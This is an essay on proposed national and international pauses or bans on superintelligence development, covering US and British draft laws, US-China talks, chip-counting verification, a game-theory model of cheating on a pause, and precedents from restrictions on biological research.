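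In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump puts the American lead at a year or more and says the country is "not going to be putting on brakes". With a lead that long, the United States could stop for some months and still be ahead, though his supporters could fairly answer that the pause in the Sanders bill has no end date.

Casar and Sanders treat a national law as the first step towards a treaty. Casar argues that American rules would show other countries that the United States is serious. He adds that Chinese models benefit from American technology, so slowing American laboratories would slow Chinese ones too. According to the Los Angeles Times, Sanders points to the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev.

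Reagan's example supports negotiating more than stopping first. He put new missiles into Europe in 1983 while talks were going on, and the treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy theirs, with inspectors to check. Biological weapons are a closer precedent for Casar's plan. President Richard Nixon gave them up in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. But that treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

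### Treaties and export controls in the bills

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the American bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world. ExecutiveGov confirms that the version they introduced on 23 September kept these aims. The new AI department would work on the agreements with the State Department. The American pause would be compulsory even without an agreement, and Casar says some people in the technology industry object to this.

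The British draft is more specific about the treaty. ControlAI's text would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban with inspections and enforcement, a way for other countries to join later, and measures to pressure those that stay out. Britain would have to host or co-host a meeting of ministers every six months and report to Parliament annually on the negotiations. The draft requires Britain to talk to the other members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, but lets the Home Secretary decide whether to talk to China. It contains no export controls.

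The draft would also make it hard for a British laboratory to escape the ban just by renting computers abroad. Its offences apply if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens in the United Kingdom, so a company would probably have to move its researchers as well as its training runs. That would stop some companies from leaving, but it would not affect laboratories that were never in Britain.

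The United States and China are still a long way from such a treaty. At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing models before release.

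Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports that the United States will keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Neither measure limits how capable an AI system either country may build. Some people who don't back the Sanders bill still support a treaty. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thinks the bill goes too far, but he has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between the two presidents.

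### Counting chips

Supporters of a treaty think inspectors could verify it because training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 100 days it performs about 3.46 × 10^21, so a model that takes 3 × 10^25 operations needs

(3 × 10^25) / (3.46 × 10^21) ≈ 8,700 chips.

These would draw about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, or 12 megawatts in total, as much as roughly 10,000 American homes. A power company would notice, and so might anyone studying satellite pictures. Inspectors could also count chips at the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

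Smaller models are much easier to hide. Training one with 10^24 operations in 100 days would take about 290 chips, which fit in a single room. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, would therefore forbid training above 10^24 operations and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The aim is to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. Medical researchers would depend on exemptions, since training the protein model ESM3 took about 10^24 operations.

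Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for. The same chips can answer customers' questions and, hours later, train a new model, so inspectors would have to see records of the work the chips did. Governments may refuse because the data centres could also hold military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country.

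### How long an agreement could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement between two countries, one six months ahead of the other. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already learned. In the model, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan derived this figure from his other assumptions and did not measure it, so it is not evidence for Casar's claim about Chinese models.

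If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so it takes longer than six months to catch up. With constant research speeds,

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the ratio is 2, and a six-month lead takes 12 months to disappear. If the follower copies nothing, it catches up in six.

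In this model the leader could therefore pause alone for up to 12 months without being overtaken. If it spent the time on safety research, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 80%, when both countries race, to 29%. If it used its chips to serve customers and did no research, the probability would be 71%. Slowing down instead of pausing, under the monthly ceiling on risk that Gan examines in his other paper, would reduce the danger from the leader's own AI but raise the global probability to 97%. The leader would slow down most at the dangerous late stage, which would give the follower time to reach that stage too.

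If both countries pause and continue their safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls to 27% after 12 months, 7% after 24 and 2.3% after 36. But these figures assume that the first country to finish developing its AI somehow ends the danger from the other. If the second country also finishes developing its AI, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe rather than 7%.

A mutual pause also gets easier to cheat on the longer it lasts. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips, doubling their computing power every six months, and that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. A secret programme would therefore run faster if it started later in the pause.

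| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement to each country, after monitoring costs (racing = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The last column comes from a game in which each country scores 2.5 points if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. A cheat caught in time ends up in a race, so if the chance of being caught is c, cheating is worth

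3.2 − 2.2c points.

This is no better than complying once c reaches 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to reach that 32%, so the countries have to pay for more monitoring. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating, and both would rather race. The agreement could last to month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never sign if it cost twice as much. A verified promise by both to do the same safety research would extend the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

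A 32% chance of detection removes the average profit from cheating, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. People who fear extinction would presumably want a much higher chance of detection, which would cost more.

Most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan takes the length and risk of full-speed development from the AI Futures Project's judgments, as in his other paper, along with the six-month lead and the initial 12-month catch-up time. He chose the scores and monitoring costs himself, and admits that no evidence guides the values he gives to national survival and control. The scores also assume a 40% risk from racing, half the 80% in his simulation. When he uses the simulated risks instead, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting the race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat, so the threat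 to restart does not deter the follower.

The 18.9-month figure therefore shouldn't be treated as a forecast. Its direction is easier to trust, since a country with more chips could move faster if it broke an agreement. That is a problem for the AI Futures Project's own Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. If they also stopped installing new AI chips, the catch-up time in Gan's equations would stay at 12 months, but hospitals and laboratories would be limited to their existing computing power.

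Export controls that keep China short of chips could make a treaty last longer once it exists, because a follower six months behind but with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at Gan's monitoring cost. But the controls also give China a reason not to sign a treaty that would lock in its disadvantage. Better security at American laboratories might achieve more, because halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3.

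### Four restrictions in biology

Biologists have more experience of stopping research than AI developers do. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, DNA joined from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Nobody seems to have broken the pause. It ended after seven months, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions that would let most of the work resume.

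The pause itself probably did very little harm to medicine, but the official American guidelines that followed in 1976 had more effect. In 1978 a Harvard team took its attempt to make human insulin to a military laboratory in England, because the guidelines required a more secure laboratory than it had at home. The Californian company Genentech succeeded first, using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines didn't restrict in the same way. Regulators approved its insulin in 1982. By then the US government had relaxed most of the rules because the feared accidents had not happened.

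The US government restricted only its own funding for research on embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed, of which only 21 proved usable. Scientists could still use private or state money, and in 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion for the field. President Barack Obama lifted the limit in March 2009, after seven and a half years.

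Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated in 2012 that American research on human embryonic stem cells had fallen 35–40% below the expected level, with most of the loss between 2001 and 2003. The recovery came mainly from elite universities and from Americans with foreign partners, so the funding limit did most harm to scientists who couldn't find other money. In 2006 a Japanese team led by Shinya Yamanaka showed how to turn adult mouse cells into something very like embryonic ones, and did the same with human cells a year later. Nobody has a good estimate of how many patients the funding limit harmed.

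The third restriction also worked through funding. In October 2014 the US government stopped paying for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The pause initially covered 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten after researchers argued that some of the work was needed for vaccines. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a process for reviewing such experiments one by one. The pause probably had little effect on science as a whole because it involved so few projects, though some researchers lost months.

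Defining which gain-of-function research the US funding pause covered caused more trouble than the pause itself. In 2016 officials decided that the pause did not cover a project to alter bat coronaviruses, partly carried out at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, and critics still dispute that decision. The pause also did not bind scientists abroad who had no American money. In May 2025 Trump ordered another pause on dangerous gain-of-function research.

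Bans on heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo and of any descendants, have lasted longest. A European treaty has forbidden it since the late 1990s. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it. Most of these bans have no end date. They do not cover other gene editing, and in late 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that edits patients' own blood cells.

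In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Chinese rules already forbade this but carried no clear criminal penalty, so a court jailed him for three years for practising medicine illegally. China later made such editing a crime. The bans remained in place after the scandal, but people are still looking for ways around them. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up backed by Sam Altman, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

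### Why some held and others leaked

The two funding restrictions did not fully stop the work they targeted because other people could pay for it. AI companies use private money, so a similar limit would hardly affect them. The bills' drafters were therefore right to choose prohibitions. A funding limit would work better against brain emulation, at least for now, because governments and charities pay for much of the brain mapping it depends on. A few billionaires could change that by replacing the lost money, as California voters did for stem cell research.

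Bans are also easier to enforce when few people can do the work and others can see them doing it. In 1974 only a few laboratories could join DNA from different organisms, and their scientists knew one another and wanted to publish. He Jiankui needed little more than embryos, cheap editing tools and a clinic, and he kept his work secret until the twins were born. Frontier AI now resembles the first case because it needs enormous data centres, but it will come to resemble the second if developers need less computing power each year. Mapping a human brain would be even harder to hide, at least until it became much cheaper. But once an emulation existed, a thief could copy the file, and a ban on running it would be far harder to enforce than a ban on making it.

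The rewards for cheating look like the biggest threat to a ban on AI. Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of work, and no government thought that its survival depended on recombinant DNA. Companies and governments expect enormous wealth and power from superintelligence, so they have a much stronger motive to cheat than the biologists had. Dying people would have a motive to evade a ban on uploading. Patients already travel to Switzerland for assisted dying, and one country that allowed uploading would be enough to attract those who wanted it.

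People are more willing to accept a ban when good substitutes exist. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead of editing them, and Yamanaka's reprogrammed adult cells reduced the need for embryos in stem cell research. Specialised medical AI could make a ban on superintelligence easier to accept, which is a practical reason to exempt such AI from the ban. If brain preservation remained legal, some patients could use it to wait for uploading to become legal.

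A pause is also easier to keep if people know what will end it. The scientists of 1974 were waiting for a conference. The end of the American AI pause depends on a department that might never open, and the permanent bans have no planned end.

A ban on advanced AI would have to hold more reliably than even a successful ban in biology. The ban on editing embryos could fail once, with three children affected, and still prevent thousands of other cases, but if supporters of a ban on superintelligence are right, a single failure could kill everyone. A ban that only delayed the first failure by ten years could still be worth having if researchers used the time well, but it should be judged as a delay, including the medical harm that delay would cause.

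### The power needed to enforce a ban

A worldwide ban would need inspectors in data centres, registers of chips, and some way to deal with a country that refused to join. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. Many people who fear superintelligence share Kurzweil's worry about giving governments this much power.

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that restricting one more research programme would add little to the power states already have. They point out that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Governments would also be forbidden to build superintelligence themselves, so the ban would not give them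 a monopoly on it. Because frontier AI needs so many chips and so much electricity, they think enforcement need not intrude on ordinary people any more than controls on nuclear technology do.

This is a good answer for today's technology. It fits the draft British law fairly well, since inspectors could enter company premises but not private homes. It works less well for countries that refuse to sign, because bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent. The chemical weapons treaty is also an imperfect precedent. It has inspectors and nearly every country is a member, yet international investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

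The answer also gets weaker with time. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that in ten years people might be able to do serious AI development on a laptop if chips and methods keep improving. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling to a third each year, then after ten years a model that takes 3 × 10^25 operations today would take

(3 × 10^25) / 3^10 ≈ 5 × 10^20 operations.

One powerful graphics card performing 10^14 operations a second could do that in about two months, in somebody's bedroom.

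Yudkowsky and Soares would stop research on better chips and methods now. But a mathematician can work out a new method on paper and email it to a friend. To stop methods from spreading, governments would have to monitor what researchers write and share, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. If they didn't, better methods might eventually let people build advanced AI on home computers, and governments would have to search homes to enforce the ban. A ban lasting a few years could probably avoid both measures, but under a permanent one, governments would eventually have to accept more risk or watch people more closely.
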